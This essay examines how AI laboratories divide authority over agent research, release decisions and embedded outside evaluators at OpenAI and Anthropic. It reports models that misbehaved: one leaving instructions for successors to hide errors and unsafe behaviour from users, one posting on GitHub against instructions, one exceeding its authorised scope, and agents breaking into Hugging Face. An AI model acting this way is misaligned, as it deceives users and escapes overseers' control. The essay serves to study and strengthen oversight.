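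Leading research also doesn't give a model the right to decide how the company uses the results. In another Anthropic project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best expected result, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a laboratory that adopted it on the score alone could have made a mistake.

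OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which people still choose the research goals and which findings to follow up, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Agents carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's data offer some support for this account. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what agents wrote, and over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

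By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. A researcher responsible for an average share of that work who spent two hours a day checking it would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work. She would still choose which results to pursue, but mostly from summaries written by agents. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, she could keep formal authority while the agents gained some real authority.

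### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, divides the release decision among three groups:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
- OpenAI Leadership makes the final decision.
- A committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI says its advisory group may recommend releasing a model, evaluating it further or strengthening its protections. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous has "High" capability and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could create new routes to severe harm has "Critical" capability and also needs safeguards during development.

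OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's models had begun to approach or cross thresholds in the framework, which largely dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety reviews between stages of development and keeps the advisory group and the board committee.

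The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 to centre it on published risk reports.

These decision-makers depend on other people's tests and summaries. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report were right, OpenAI Leadership would still have the right to decide but might know less about what it was approving.

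The nonprofit that controls OpenAI is another possible check. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that after OpenAI's restructuring the nonprofit kept total control only over safety decisions, a narrow area. The group sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight.

Restricting one model may also have less effect than it seems. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, a model that might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The following week, OpenAI allocated 59.2% less computing power to training and experiments with Astra-class models, but 17.2% more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. Restricting Astra is enough if the danger comes only from that model, but if it comes from how agents run in general, the restriction has to cover the other models too.

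### When a model helps to assess itself

Models now help make many assessments that people rely on. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to rate Claude's coding sessions, and OpenAI uses software agents to classify research tasks by whether they succeeded. People couldn't read all of this material, so some automated sorting is hard to avoid.

There is also evidence against letting a model vouch for its successor. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The finding doesn't show that the model would give a false answer in every safety test, but it makes a clean result from a related model weaker evidence of safety.

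A laboratory could treat a model's safety assessment as a lead-only output, meaning that a warning would be enough for staff to start an investigation, but a clean result alone could not justify a release. Staff would also need to examine a random sample of the cases the model had passed, because reading only the warnings would not show them what it had missed.

### Two OpenAI models that exceeded their authority

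In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub, a site where developers share code, against its instructions. The model could post only because it had a working route to the site. The laboratory can block that route for tasks that don't require public posting, and have a person approve each post for tasks that do. Approval before posting matters because other people may copy a post before anyone deletes it.

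Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Ordinary tests can miss cases where an agent exceeds its authority. If an engineer asks an agent to repair one database and it also repairs a second without permission, the agent will pass a test that checks only whether the databases work. The laboratory therefore needs to separately count the steps an agent takes outside its authority. Even a low rate can matter, because an agent that exceeded its scope in one task out of 1,000 would commit 1,000 violations a day if it handled a million tasks a day.

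Holding back a model's public release protects customers, but a laboratory may already be using the model internally long before the planned release. Much of the argument for placing outside evaluators inside the companies concerns this period of internal use.

### What outside evaluators could add

Outside evaluators have often tested a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

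In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The companies have since announced different arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the terms of that access.

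In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's role is to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
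| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff, but not customer data, protected legal communications or model architecture | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the employees in advance; the team must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but may require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI may limit the evidence it makes public |

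The evaluators METR and Apollo Research may both speak publicly about limits on their work. METR can say that Anthropic's redactions were excessive without revealing what was redacted, and Apollo Research can explain the conditions OpenAI set. According to UA.News, OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable to the company.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and can't read its internal messages. She says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds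 Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

Von Arx's objection is serious. An employee who knows that a test went wrong may not be on the approved list, and having to involve the company could discourage them from speaking. The arrangement is more useful for checking a claim OpenAI has already made than for finding a problem nobody has told the evaluators about.

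Some of the other assessments are narrow but useful. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which the research organisation will examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. If those evaluations were poor, good results from them would mean little. Goodfire will analyse models during training, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

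Embedded evaluators can bring competence, information and some independence to a release decision, but the company still makes the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

An outside review can still change the argument behind a decision. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report. But METR published its reviews in May, about three months after the report's date, which is too late for them to work as an approval gate.

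OpenAI and Anthropic could give evaluators' findings more weight by requiring a written answer to each serious one before a release. The answer would name the person who accepted the remaining risk and list the evidence they had seen, and the evaluator could publish a response. A veto for evaluators would be stronger, but a small nonprofit that relies on the company for access might hesitate to use it. A written answer would leave the decision with the company's leaders but make it much harder for them to claim later that nobody had warned them.
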